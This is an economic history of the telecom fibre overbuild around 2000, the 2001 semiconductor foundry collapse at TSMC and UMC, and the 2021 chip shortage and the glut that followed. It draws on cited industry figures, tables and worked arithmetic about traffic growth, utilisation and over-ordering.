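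In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce was still repeating the old claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010), in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, traces the department's references through a white paper by the software company Inktomi to Mike O'Dell, chief scientist of WorldCom's internet subsidiary, UUNet. UUNet's chief operating officer made a similar claim as late as September 2000.

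Doubling every 100 days means 3.65 doublings a year, so traffic would grow by a factor of 2^3.65, or about 12.6. Starting from 1, the two growth rates give:

| After | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 12.6 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 years | 158 | 4 | 39 |
| 3 years | 1,978 | 8 | 247 |

A carrier that built for the faster rate would be using 0.4% of its network after three years.

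Anyone could have used simple arithmetic to check the popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated that, at that rate, traffic would have grown about 17-million-fold in the six years from the end of 1994. Even with 500 million internet users, a generous estimate, each would have had to average 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were online for less than an hour a day.

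Carriers made a second mistake when they applied the internet's supposed growth to everything they carried. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of US long-distance bandwidth, according to Odlyzko's estimates with Kerry Coffman. Voice calls used 45% and were growing 10% a year, and private data lines used the other 45% and were growing 40%. If total bandwidth in use was 100 at that point, four years at those rates would give

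$$45 \times 1.1^4 + 45 \times 1.4^4 + 10 \times 2^4 \approx 66 + 173 + 160 = 399.$$

That is fourfold growth, about the same as Odlyzko's estimate of the actual growth in demand by the end of 2001. If internet traffic had instead doubled every 100 days, by then it alone would have needed about 2,500 times the bandwidth of the whole 1997 network. Building very fast made sense to anyone who believed in that growth rate. James Crowe, head of the new carrier Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that the rapid doubling proved the country's fibre would be unable to meet demand within a few years.

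The claim survived partly because nobody had complete figures. Hecht points out that AT&T, when it was a monopoly, published its traffic figures to persuade regulators to approve expansion. Once carriers had to compete, they kept these figures secret.

The claim also had some basis in UUNet's own business. Dreazen's sources said that UUNet routinely counted capacity as traffic, and O'Dell's slides, which Odlyzko reproduces, show its capacity rising about sevenfold a year between mid-1997 and mid-1999. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked at WorldCom, defended the figure as an honest account of the demand UUNet saw from customers, many of them internet service providers ordering capacity for their own expansion. Chipmakers make a similar mistake when they treat orders placed during a shortage as a sign of what final users need.

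Some people in the industry thought that actual demand hardly mattered because any new capacity would create its own traffic. A transatlantic link run by SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, provides some evidence against this. The link was badly congested in late 1998, so SWITCH tripled its capacity. Traffic grew faster for a short while, then returned to its usual growth rate. Between 1996 and early 2001, traffic on the link grew 88% a year and capacity grew 165%. Users wanted the extra capacity mostly because a link with plenty of room responds faster.

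### Better optics made the surplus much larger

In the mid-1990s the busiest fibre systems carried 2.5 gigabits (billion bits) per second on each strand. Wavelength-division multiplexing, which reached the market in 1996, sends many colours of light down the same strand, each carrying its own data. The equipment maker Ciena offered 16 colours that year. Optical amplifiers boost all the colours together, so a carrier does not need separate electronics for each one along the route. By 2002 a carrier could buy systems with 80 colours at 10 gigabits per second each, for a total of 800 gigabits per second on one strand, 320 times the mid-1990s rate.

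Odlyzko estimates that optical advances multiplied the potential capacity of each fibre strand by about 100 from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. With five times as many strands, the network could carry about 500 times as much, while demand had grown fourfold. Even if nobody had laid fibre after 1997, the new optics would have raised potential capacity relative to demand 25-fold. DRAM makers had a milder form of this problem when smaller circuits raised the output of their existing factories.

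Odlyzko estimated in Laser Focus World that total traffic on US internet backbones averaged about 300 gigabits per second in late 2002. One fully equipped fibre strand could carry more than twice that. Peak traffic was three to four times the average, so two strands would usually have been enough. Real networks need far more, because traffic goes to thousands of places and carriers want spare routes in case a cable is cut, but each new cable had 90 strands.

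A strand of fibre carries nothing until someone installs lasers and switches at its ends, so carriers did not buy all 500 times the capacity. The industry calls installing this equipment "lighting" the fibre, and calls fibre without it "dark". Carriers that left a strand dark saved the cost of the electronics, but they could not recover the money they had spent on the glass and the trench.

### How much of the fibre was in use

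Published estimates of the share of fibre in use ranged from under 3% to 35%, mainly because analysts were measuring different things. The research firm TeleGeography found that 2.7% of installed US fibre was in use, according to Dreazen. The investment bank Merrill Lynch put the worldwide figure at under 9%, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, reports that Merrill Lynch also estimated that US carriers had lit 35% of their fibre, and that traffic used an average of 3% of the active capacity. People often confused that 3% with the share of fibre lit.

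It makes sense for carriers to bury many more strands than they need in the first few years and leave some of the fibre dark, because digging is expensive and they expect a cable to last for decades. Networks also need spare capacity for peaks. Merrill Lynch put normal average use at 15%, compared with 10.7% in 2002.

OFS Fitel, a fibre manufacturer, used that 10.7% average utilisation to predict a shortage by the winter of 2002. It assumed that peak traffic was ten times the average, which would require 107% of existing capacity. The president of the Telecommunications Industry Association expected that some callers would not get a dial tone. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were only five or six times the average, which would use 54 to 64% of capacity, a little below the 70% at which planners usually add more. No general shortage followed, and wireline investment fell again in 2003. OFS Fitel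 had a commercial interest in predicting a shortage, but the dispute shows how sensitive these utilisation figures are to the assumed ratio of peak to average traffic.

Prices are better evidence that the carriers had built too much capacity. According to Dreazen, bandwidth prices fell an average of 65% a year for two years, or 88% in total. At those prices, most of the long-distance data carriers could not pay their debts.

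### The bankruptcies, and suppliers that lent to their customers

Total US telecom revenue rose from $190 billion in 1995 to $302 billion in 2001, then fell 2.7% in 2002, according to Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*. Investment fell 35% that year. Customers had barely cut their spending, but carriers had borrowed in expectation of growth that did not come.

XO Communications defaulted on $4.9 billion of bonds in 2001, according to *Defaults hit new record levels, says Moody's*. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, after an accounting fraud of about $11 billion, and defaulted on more than $23 billion of bonds, according to Moody's figures in CFO. Telecom companies accounted for more than half the value of all corporate defaults Moody's recorded that year. Altman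 and Bana's *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* reports that a record $96.9 billion of US high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue, defaulted in 2002, or 12.8% of the total. Holders of defaulted telecom bonds recovered about 16 cents on the dollar on average.

Michael Powell, the chairman of the FCC, told the Senate that nearly 500,000 people had lost their jobs and that telecom companies had lost about $2 trillion of market value in two years (Powell, 2002, *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*). The lost market value is a poor measure of waste, since much of it only reflected high share prices. Odlyzko estimated spending on unnecessary networks at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere (quoted in TaoSecurity, 2003, *Words Matter*).

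The carriers' equipment suppliers fared even worse than the carriers' revenue would suggest. Corning, the largest fibre maker, idled its plants and laid off 12,000 workers. JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, cut its staff by more than half and wrote off nearly $50 billion, mostly from companies it had bought at inflated prices with its own shares. Cisco took a charge of more than $2 billion for surplus inventory in 2001.

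Some suppliers had also lent their customers the money to buy from them, a practice called vendor financing. Lucent, AT&T's former equipment division, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by late 2000, and Nortel of Canada had promised several billion more. Suppose a supplier lends a carrier $100 to buy equipment that cost $60 to make. The supplier reports a sale of $100 and a profit of $40, although it has received no cash. If the carrier fails and the supplier recovers 16% of the loan, or $16, it has lost $44. It has also lost a customer, so its sales fall at the same time.

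Winstar, which connected office buildings by radio and fibre, is the best-known case of a carrier borrowing from its equipment supplier. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to advance more money, and another carrier, IDT, bought most of its assets for about $42 million. A US appeals court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need so that Lucent could report higher sales. Lucent and Nortel wrote off much of what they had lent to carriers.

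Vendor loans paid for a fairly small part of the fibre boom, though they now come up often in discussions of Nvidia's support for its own customers. Lucent's $8 billion in commitments covered several years of purchases, while carriers invested $118 billion in 2000 alone. Buyers of bonds and shares put up far more than the vendors did. The loans probably mattered most for the weakest carriers, which had few other ways to borrow, and they made the vendors' sales look healthier than they were.

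### Who got the networks, and what the fibre was good for

The buyers of failed networks paid very little. The carrier 360networks spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that later sold for $18 million, or 2% of its cost, according to Odlyzko. Running it cost $10 million a year. To recover its investment over ten years, the original owner would have needed $95 million a year before interest, while the new owner needed about $12 million. The new owner could break even by charging an eighth of what the original owner would have needed to charge. The cable's lit capacity was nearly three times the average internet traffic across the whole Atlantic, so owners of competing cables could not easily ignore it.

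Bankruptcy did little to reduce the surplus of fibre, just as it did little to reduce DRAM capacity at Elpida and Qimonda. Hogendorn compares fibre with nineteenth-century American railroads, whose insolvent lines came out of bankruptcy with less debt and went on competing. McLeodUSA was under bankruptcy protection in 2002 and again in 2005, according to Caslon. Carriers that only leased their routes could leave the market more easily.

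Level 3 avoided bankruptcy, helped by $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett in 2002, and spent much of the next decade buying other networks, including Genuity, the former Williams network, Broadwing and Global Crossing. CenturyLink, now called Lumen, bought Qwest in 2011 and Level 3 in 2017. In 2001, Qwest, Level 3 and the four networks Level 3 later bought had owned nearly a third of the route miles in Hogendorn's table.

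Carriers lit the spare strands gradually, route by route, so the surplus has no single end date. By the end of 2001, potential capacity had grown 125 times more than demand. According to Brogan's figures, US data traffic rose 420-fold from 2000 to 2013, or 59% a year. As a rough estimate, demand growing at that rate would take about ten years to increase 125-fold and would catch up around 2012. Carriers would have needed to light new strands on busy routes long before then, while better optics let them wait on other routes. Wireline investment stayed between $25 billion and $32 billion a year from 2003 to 2013, well under half its peak, even though the network was carrying hundreds of times more data by the end of that period.

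Cheap bandwidth probably helped later internet companies. Odlyzko calculated in 2002 that the long-distance capacity for one home broadband user cost about $3 a month. If that cost had fallen 88% in two years, as bandwidth prices generally had, it would have started at about $24, or half of a typical $50 broadband bill. YouTube started in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007, and by 2013 video made up more than four fifths of US data traffic. Google and other large internet companies also leased dark fibre to connect their data centres.

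But the overbuild was only partly responsible. Optics had increased potential capacity 100-fold and new fibre only fivefold, so long-distance bandwidth would have become much cheaper even without the overbuild. Long-distance transport was also a small part of the cost of internet service. Odlyzko estimated it at about $2 billion a year in a US business market of $15 billion. For video, fast home connections were scarcer than long-distance capacity. The United States had 2.8 million broadband lines at the end of 1999 and 19.9 million three years later, and telephone and cable companies had to pay for those separately.

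The ducts lasted best because carriers can pull new cable through them without digging. The fibre has also lasted well. It had an engineering life of 25 to 30 years when carriers bought it, but in 2002 some engineers expected much of it to become useless sooner because it distorted faster signals. From about 2010, new receivers could correct much of that distortion electronically, which made old fibre useful at higher speeds.

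Odlyzko thought the surplus of optical and routing equipment was a less severe problem than the surplus of fibre, partly because lasers, switches and routers became obsolete within a few years. Carriers had to buy new equipment as traffic grew, which helped its makers, but they could go on using the old fibre for years without ordering more.

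## The foundry collapse of 2001

The telecom bust reached chip factories before carriers had cut much of their own spending. US telecom investment fell only about 6% in 2001 and dropped steeply a year later, but world chip sales fell 32% in 2001, the worst year on record. Foundries lost an unusually large share of their work. Burggraaf (2002), surveying Asian foundries for the trade magazine Solid State Technology, reported that TSMC used 41% of its capacity in the third quarter and UMC, the second-largest foundry, used 36%, though both had been full a year earlier.

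### Cisco's surplus parts

Cisco made routers and switches, the machines that direct internet traffic. In April 2001, the company said demand had exceeded its expectations for most of 2000. Parts were scarce, so it stocked up on components with long lead times and committed to buy more, according to *Exhibit 13*, the financial section of its 2001 annual report.

Cisco's quarterly sales fell 36% in six months, from $6.7 billion in the quarter to January 2001 to $4.73 billion in the next quarter and $4.3 billion in the quarter to July (Cisco, 2002). Its accounts had contained only a faint warning. Cisco had set aside $338 million for surplus inventory in the half-year to January, up from $154 million a year earlier. In the next quarter alone it took an extra charge of $2.25 billion, slightly more than it normally spent on making a whole quarter's products.

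Cisco found little use for the surplus. By the end of July, it had used $49 million of the written-down parts in its products and scrapped $105 million. It had also settled purchase commitments for $129 million less than the $329 million it had set aside for them. Suppliers therefore seem to have accepted about 60 cents for each dollar Cisco had expected to pay. The commitments gave them some protection, but much less than completed sales would have.

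### The foundries at their peak

Many of the chips in network equipment came from fabless companies, which own no factories and hire foundries to make the chips they design. TSMC's customers included Broadcom and Altera, and UMC's included Xilinx. In April 2000 the three largest foundries, TSMC, UMC and Chartered of Singapore, planned to raise their combined output from 4.3 million wafers in 1999 to 9.1 million in 2001 (Lineback 2000, *Foundry expansions not expected to cause capacity glut*). TSMC alone planned to spend $4.4 billion in 2000 and $3.6 billion in 2001.

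Most managers and analysts thought this was safe. Integrated manufacturers, which both design and make chips, were building few new factories and sending more work to foundries. Dataquest's analyst expected the shortage to end in 2001 but did not expect a surplus that year. TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, thought strong growth would almost certainly last through the end of 2001 but was less sure about 2002.

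TSMC reportedly had orders for 40% more than it could make in the second quarter of 2000 (Taipei Times, 2000). That October its finance chief, Harvey Chang, told investors that "not a single customer" wanted to reduce its bookings for 2001. This was probably true, but the bookings were forecasts, and customers could still decide not to order. UMC's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2002, explains that customers usually placed firm orders only about two months before shipment, so UMC had no significant backlog.

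### Three quarters of collapse

The table shows TSMC's results in billions of New Taiwan dollars (NT$1 was worth about three US cents). Most of the figures come from TSMC's *4Q'2000 Investor Conference* and *2001 4th Quarter Results* (2002), and from TSMC (2003). Wafer counts are in thousands of 8-inch equivalents. The figures for the first half of 2002 are quarterly averages calculated from the annual totals.

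| Quarter | Utilisation | Wafers sold | Revenue | Operating profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2000 | 107% | 942 | 47.5 | 18.6 |
| Q4 2000 | 105% | 1,001 | 53.8 | 21.2 |
| Q1 2001 | 70% | 702 | 39.5 | 9.3 |
| Q2 2001 | 44% | 451 | 26.3 | 0.3 |
| Q3 2001 | 41% | 448 | 26.9 | 1.9 |
| Q4 2001 | 50% | 558 | 33.1 | 5.9 |
| Q1–Q2 2002 | about 76% | 658 | 40.0 | 10.1 |
| Q3 2002 | 79% | 677 | 39.8 | 8.4 |
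| Q4 2002 | 61% | 682 | 41.2 | 5.7 |

TSMC's revenue halved in two quarters. UMC's fall came slightly later and lasted longer. In June, UMC (2001) expected revenue to drop about 35% in one quarter, which it blamed on the weak economy and on customers running down their inventories. Its revenue fell another 20% in the third quarter, according to Burggraaf. Chartered was then using 22% of its capacity, and the new Malaysian foundry Silterra was using 15%. The research firm IC Insights expected utilisation across the chip industry to average 72% in 2001.

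Inventories at the foundries' customers are harder to measure because the foundries described the correction without giving figures. Chartered reported that two thirds of its 30 largest customers, which provided 80% of its revenue, saw their own sales fall from the previous quarter in the first quarter, 85% in the second and about half in the third. For the fourth quarter, 18 of the 30 expected a modest increase. This fits an inventory correction of about three quarters, with foundry orders recovering soon after customers' sales stopped falling.

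The collapse was concentrated in a few kinds of chip. TSMC's published revenue shares imply that its sales of communications chips fell 65% between the first and third quarters of 2001, from about NT$12.3 billion to NT$4.3 billion. Sales of memory made for other companies fell even faster, from about NT$7.1 billion to NT$1.6 billion, while sales of computer and consumer chips rose slightly. Cisco's sales fell by a little over a third from their peak, so the larger drop in communications chips looks like the bullwhip effect. The comparison is loose because TSMC's category also included chips for mobile phones.

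TSMC was lucky in its mix of customers. UMC blamed its decline mainly on communications, whereas more than half of TSMC's revenue came from computer chips by the end of 2001. Nvidia, then a maker of graphics chips for PCs, was TSMC's largest customer in 2002 and provided about 20% of its sales, according to TSMC's *Form 20-F* (2004).

Foundries also lost work because integrated manufacturers brought production back to their own half-empty factories. TSMC's sales to these companies fell about 60% between the last quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001. But its sales to fabless companies, which had no factories to fill, fell 44%, so foundries would have had a very bad year anyway.

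TSMC also lowered its utilisation by adding capacity. It cut its 2001 capital spending from a planned $3.6 billion to $2.2 billion, but capacity still grew 28% that year, from 3.41 million wafers to 4.38 million. In January 2001 it had planned 4.52 million, so a 39% cut in spending reduced capacity by only 3%. The machines arriving in 2001 mostly resulted from decisions made in 2000. The wafers TSMC sold in 2001 filled about 49% of its capacity, compared with about 63% if capacity had not grown.

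### Idle machines instead of cheap chips

TSMC sold 37% fewer wafers in 2001 than in 2000, but its revenue per wafer rose about 11% in US dollars. SK hynix, by contrast, shipped more after the 2019 memory bust than before it, at much lower prices.

Each wafer carries one customer's design, so a foundry has no spot market for surplus output. Price cuts can win some future work, but they bring in too few orders to fill the machines in the same quarter. A router maker with a year's supply of chips does not want more at half price, and a fabless company needs time to move a design from one foundry to another.

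TSMC's revenue per wafer rose partly because it shifted towards more advanced and expensive chips, so its prices for the same work may well have fallen. UMC's average price fell by about 14% in the third quarter of 2001 alone, mainly because its communications customers had been buying its most advanced wafers. But UMC still lost far more from the fall in volume than from lower prices.

TSMC's accounts show the cost of idle machines. In 2001 its cost of sales rose 5% although it sold 37% fewer wafers, so the cost per wafer rose about 66%. Depreciation rose from 25% of sales to 44%. In the invented chip factory described earlier, the cost per chip rose 70% when utilisation halved.

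| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC revenue (NT$bn) | 166.2 | 125.9 | 162.3 | 203.0 |
| TSMC capital spending (NT$bn) | 103.8 | 70.2 | 55.2 | 37.9 |
| TSMC utilisation | 106% | 51% | 73% | 89% |
| UMC revenue (NT$bn) | 115.6 | 69.8 | 75.4 | – |
| UMC capital spending (NT$bn) | 83.5 | 43.1 | 36.0 | – |
| UMC utilisation | 100% | 47% | 65% | – |

These annual figures come from the two companies' filings with the US securities regulator. TSMC came through surprisingly well. It roughly broke even in the second quarter of 2001 with more than half its machines idle, because it had been so profitable before. UMC made an operating loss of NT$6.4 billion that year, and in 2002 it only broke even at 65% utilisation. Under US accounting rules, TSMC's 2001 profit of NT$14.5 billion becomes a loss of NT$22.0 billion. More than half of that loss came from writing down,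 year by year, the premium it had paid for other companies.

### How long the idle capacity took to fill

TSMC had recovered quickly from its previous slump, with utilisation rising from 58% in the third quarter of 1998 to 102% three quarters later. After the 2001 collapse, utilisation took eight quarters to rise from 41% to 98%, in the third quarter of 2003. The 98% figure may slightly overstate the recovery, because from 2003 TSMC excluded test wafers and the capacity of its affiliate Vanguard from the calculation.

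The recovery was also uneven. Christmas sales raised orders in 2002, but in the fourth quarter TSMC's utilisation fell from 79% to 61%. It made 18% fewer wafers while new machines raised its capacity by 6%. Its shipments still rose slightly because it had built up stock for its customers in the third quarter. UMC's revenue was still falling in the first quarter of 2002, according to So (2002), in *UMC announces 1Q net profit and hike in capital expenditures*. Its wafer shipments then jumped 52% in one quarter and utilisation reached 72%, according to StatementDog's *聯華電子 (UMC) 2002 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of UMC's call with investors. But UMC did not expect utilisation to pass 80% until the second quarter of 2003, according to StatementDog's *聯華電子 (UMC) 2003 Q1 法說會逐字稿*.

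The newest production lines filled first. In late 2001 TSMC was using about 80% of its capacity for circuits of 0.18 microns (180 nanometres) and smaller, but less than half of its total capacity. An executive at Amkor, a chip packaging company that also offered foundry services, already suspected that capacity on the newest lines would run short. Most of the surplus capacity was in older processes, and some of that capacity never filled.

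TSMC's factories filled because its capacity had almost stopped growing, so demand only had to rise slightly above its 2000 level. The company sold 9% more wafers in 2003 than in 2000. It could make about 352,000 wafers a month at the end of 2000 and 351,000 at the end of 2002. It closed its oldest factory and moved equipment and production among the others. One of the plants it shrank came from TSMC-Acer, which it had taken over in June 2000 to add capacity quickly. That plant's capacity fell from 44,000 wafers a month to 11,800 by the end of 2003. UMC planned to cut its 8-inch capacity by a third (UMC, 2001).

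Both foundries protected their factories for 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of 8-inch wafers and cost less per chip, but these projects were still delayed. TSMC expected to finish the clean room of Fab 14, in southern Taiwan, by the end of 2001. In its annual report for 2003, it planned to start production there in the last quarter of 2004. UMC's joint venture in Singapore was officially on schedule in early 2002, though it had no opening date. UMC later admitted that the project was behind schedule, and the first equipment did not go in until January 2003.

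Foundries revised their spending plans as the market showed signs of recovery or relapse. UMC cut its 2001 plan from $1.5 billion to $1.1 billion (Chen, 2001, *UMC lowers capex, will continue development of 12-inch fabs*). TSMC first planned to spend about a quarter less in 2002 than in 2001. In March 2002 Morris Chang raised the plan to NT$90 billion (Chiu and Wang, 2002, *TSMC announces US$1 billion increase in 2002 capex, preceding government decision on*), but TSMC spent NT$55 billion.

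### Did the collapse make TSMC cautious?

In 2000, Morris Chang wanted TSMC's capacity to grow 25% a year, but it grew only 14% in total between the end of 2000 and the end of 2003. Taipei Times (2003) reported that investors were pressing Chang to cut spending, and that TSMC might spend as little as $1 billion that year and try to make better use of its existing plants. It spent about $1.1 billion, a third of the 2000 figure. In its annual report for 2003, TSMC warned that chipmakers had expanded aggressively in 2000 and seemed to be doing so again in 2004. It still planned to raise its own capacity by 18% that year.

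There is less evidence that TSMC stopped relying on its customers' forecasts. It let customers reserve capacity by paying a deposit, but at the end of 2003 those deposits totaled only $23 million, or 0.4% of that year's sales. The company said it based its capacity plans on its own long-term forecast of demand, but did not say how much it discounted what customers told it.

By 2010 TSMC had the opposite problem. Chang said demand had risen so strongly that TSMC could not fully meet it (Taipei Times, 2010). The company planned to raise capital spending from $5.9 billion in 2010 to a new record in 2011, and to add over 30% more capacity for 12-inch wafers. The shortage is only weak evidence that TSMC had learned caution from 2001, because demand was also rebounding from the 2009 recession.

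## The chip shortage of 2021 and the glut that followed

In 2001, foundry customers could abandon most of their forecasts at no cost. During the severe shortage of 2021, foundries got many customers to sign multiyear contracts and pay part of the bill in advance. Demand for phones and PCs fell in mid-2022, when many of those contracts still had years to run. The aftermath is the best recent evidence on whether customers honor such contracts.

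### How the shortage began

Car sales fell by 30 to 90% when the pandemic struck in 2020, and many carmakers cancelled chip orders, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Carmakers also used up the chips they had, according to the share prospectus of the American foundry GlobalFoundries (2021). Meanwhile, people at home were buying laptops and other electronics, and factories were busy making chips for those products. When car sales recovered, carmakers had few chips in stock and had to wait behind other customers. *True Demand Framework for Demand and Inventory Transparency within Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Ulrich, Mester and colleagues, 2025) says a chip can take up to six months to make, so even a factory with spare capacity could not have helped them quickly.

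The World Economic Forum (2021) called the rebound in car demand "a second crack of the whip". A drought in Taiwan and a cold spell that shut factories in Texas worsened the shortage, as did fires and Covid closures elsewhere.

By the end of 2021, buyers were waiting about 26 weeks for a typical chip, roughly twice as long as before the pandemic. Longer waits make demand look stronger than it is. A buyer who uses 100 chips a week and waits 13 weeks for delivery has 1,300 on order at any time. If the wait grows to 26 weeks, the buyer needs 2,600 on order. The chipmaker's order book doubles, even though the buyer is using no more chips and has not placed duplicate orders.

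Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected in 2021 and may have lost more than $210 billion in revenue, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* puts the shortfall at about 11 million vehicles. Using the lower count, each missing car cost about $26,000 in sales, often because carmakers lacked a chip worth a few dollars. Ordering twice as many chips as needed costs little compared with losing those sales.

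### What chip users told the US government

In September 2021 the U.S. Department of Commerce asked chipmakers and their customers for data on the shortage, and more than 150 companies replied. The department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that buyers' median demand for the chips they singled out was up to 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, and that supply had not kept up. Buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' worth to less than five, so a two-week closure at a chip factory in Asia could stop an assembly line in the United States.

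The stock figure has a narrower basis than most news reports suggested. It covers 160 components that companies named as the hardest to buy (Electronic Design, *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*), and the median comes from 25 chip users (Knight, *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*). Buyers naturally name parts they have run low on, so the figure is weak evidence of how much stock they held of their other chips.

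Most of the scarce chips were made with old production processes. They included microcontrollers with circuits of 40 to 250 nanometres, as well as analog chips that manage power or handle radio signals. Respondents named a lack of factory capacity as the main bottleneck. Chip factories had been running at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, and the industry responded by building more. Its annual capital spending had never exceeded $115 billion before 2021, but the US Semiconductor Industry Association expected it to reach close to $150 billion that year and more in 2022.

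The Commerce Department noted that some of the new capacity could open as early as the second half of 2022. In January 2022, that capacity seemed likely to help relieve the shortage. The survey's respondents did not expect the shortage to end within six months, and US officials thought it would last until at least the second half of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Biden Team Says Global Chip Shortage to Stretch Through 2022* (2022). But the first new lines were due to open just as demand for consumer electronics was falling.

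### How much of the demand was double ordering?

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the survey did not show evidence of hoarding, according to Reuters' *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*. That was fair for the chips on the list, since a buyer with five days' stock is not hoarding. But low stocks do not rule out double ordering, because a carmaker with three days' stock may have placed the same order with three distributors. The excess orders stay on the books until supply improves. The department's published results compare demand and stocks with 2019, but they do not compare orders with the number of chips buyers used.

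Other observers were fairly sure that buyers were ordering too much. In June 2021 Willy Shih of Harvard Business School said notebook makers were ordering extra chips because of the shortage, according to Marketplace's *What the beer game can teach about supply chain challenges* (2021). The National (2022) described over-ordering of chips as widespread. Hyun Song Shin, head of research at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), was more cautious. In *Bottlenecks, labour markets and inflation in the wake of the pandemic* (2021), he blamed a mixture of limited supply, strong demand and bullwhip-type behaviour, and added that stockpiling is prudent for a single firm but can be self-defeating when every firm does it.

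*Are bottlenecks bullwhip?* (2022), a reposted news item, reports that by May 2022 Shin saw the rise in chip supply above its pre-pandemic level as a possible sign of over-ordering. The argument is weak on its own, because supply above the 2019 level would still have been too low if real demand had grown by the 17% that buyers reported.

None of these sources estimates how much double ordering took place. Ulrich and colleagues, who work for the chipmakers Infineon and NXP, don't either, though they wrote several years later. They call the excess "tactical demand" and propose a monthly survey that would encrypt each company's answers, so that buyers could report their real needs without risking their allocation. Large chipmakers probably still cannot tell real orders from tactical ones if they still want such a survey.

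Ulrich and colleagues also ran a program to detect anomalies in US economic data. It flagged manufacturers' inventories, including those of farm machinery, as unusual in July and November 2021. Manufacturers may have been stockpiling parts, but inventory statistics also count unfinished goods, so tractors missing a single chip would have the same effect.

Later sales give better evidence of over-ordering. GlobalFoundries' revenue from phone chips fell 19% in 2023, while worldwide smartphone shipments fell by only 3 or 4%. Its customers' chip inventories were still growing in the first half of that year, a year after consumer demand had weakened. Phone companies and their suppliers had clearly bought far more chips than they needed, though some of the excess arose because they misjudged how many phones people would buy. Carmakers may have placed extra orders too, but their shortage was real,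 since it kept them from building millions of vehicles. Over-ordering was probably heavy in consumer electronics and lighter in cars, but no published study establishes a figure for either.

### The bust of 2022–2023

The change reached foundries slowly. In July 2022 the three largest in Taiwan still expected to use at least 95% of their capacity in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade paper, although some designers of display chips had already cut their orders. UMC used all of its capacity that quarter. In the fourth quarter its revenue fell 12.7% from the previous quarter, and revenue from one of its oldest processes fell 47%, according to TrendForce figures published by TechPowerUp. By the end of 2023 UMC was using about two thirds of its capacity, and its revenue for the year was down 20%.

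TSMC's revenue fell 8.7% in dollars in 2023, to $69.3 billion. It no longer publishes its utilisation, but it warned investors in late 2022 that its 7- and 6-nanometre lines would be less full than in the previous three years. TSMC cut its capital spending from $36 billion to $30 billion.

Memory makers did much worse. These operating results come from the three companies' annual accounts. Samsung's chip division also makes processors and runs a foundry, and Micron's financial year ends around the start of September.

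| Company | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung's chip division | +23.8 trillion won | −14.9 trillion won |
| SK hynix | +6.8 trillion won | −7.7 trillion won |
| Micron | +$9.7 billion | −$5.7 billion |

Together they lost about $23 billion. The whole DRAM industry had lost $8 billion in the first three quarters of 2008, when it was much smaller. SK hynix, which had stayed profitable in every quarter of the 2019 bust, lost money for four quarters in a row. Micron's revenue halved, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion.

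The makers cut back one at a time. Micron announced in November 2022 that it would start about 20% fewer wafers, and later raised the cut to nearly 30%. It reduced its capital spending from about $12 billion to $7 billion. SK hynix said it would cut its investment by more than half. Samsung did not announce a cut in memory output until April 2023, and it left its total capital spending almost unchanged at about 53 trillion won. As in 2007, the largest producer was willing to bear losses for longer than its rivals. The cuts also left the industry less able to respond when AI demand for memory grew rapidly.

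### Scarce car chips and idle phone lines

The shortage of older chips outlasted the boom in consumer electronics. A lack of chips was still holding back manufacturers in September 2022, though less than in 2021, according to Igan, Rungcharoenkitkul and Takahashi in *Online annex for Bulletin on "Global supply chain disruptions"*, a BIS publication. GlobalFoundries' sales in its different markets diverged in 2023, according to Insider Monkey's *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Inc. (NASDAQ:GFS) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024).

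| Market | Change in GlobalFoundries' revenue, 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Cars | about +180% |
| Home and industrial devices | −6% |
| Smartphones | −19% |
| PCs | about −30% |
| Communications and data centres | −39% |

Part of this had little to do with the cycle. The company had been winning car business for years, and some of that work happened to reach full production in 2023. Its data-centre customers were moving to circuits smaller than 10 nanometres, which it does not make. A foundry could not simply switch its idle phone capacity to car chips. Converting a line from one process to another takes time and often new machines, and carmakers test chips from a new factory at length before accepting them.

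A shortage of one chip can also cause a surplus of others. Suppose a laptop needs ten kinds of chip, and its maker receives all it ordered of nine kinds but only 80% of the tenth. It can finish only 80% of the laptops it planned. Each month it is left with a fifth of a month's supply of the other nine, so after five months it has a full month's supply of chips it cannot use. It will eventually cut its orders for those nine while still trying to get more of the tenth. Some of the stock in 2021 probably built up this way, without any hoarding.

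AI accelerators sold far better than almost all other chips in 2023. Nvidia, which had taken a charge for surplus chips in 2022, more than tripled its data-centre revenue, from $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion the following year. World chip sales still fell 8.2% in 2023. TSMC said in July that processors for AI servers made up only about 6% of its revenue, so even very fast growth could not make up for weak sales of phones and PCs.

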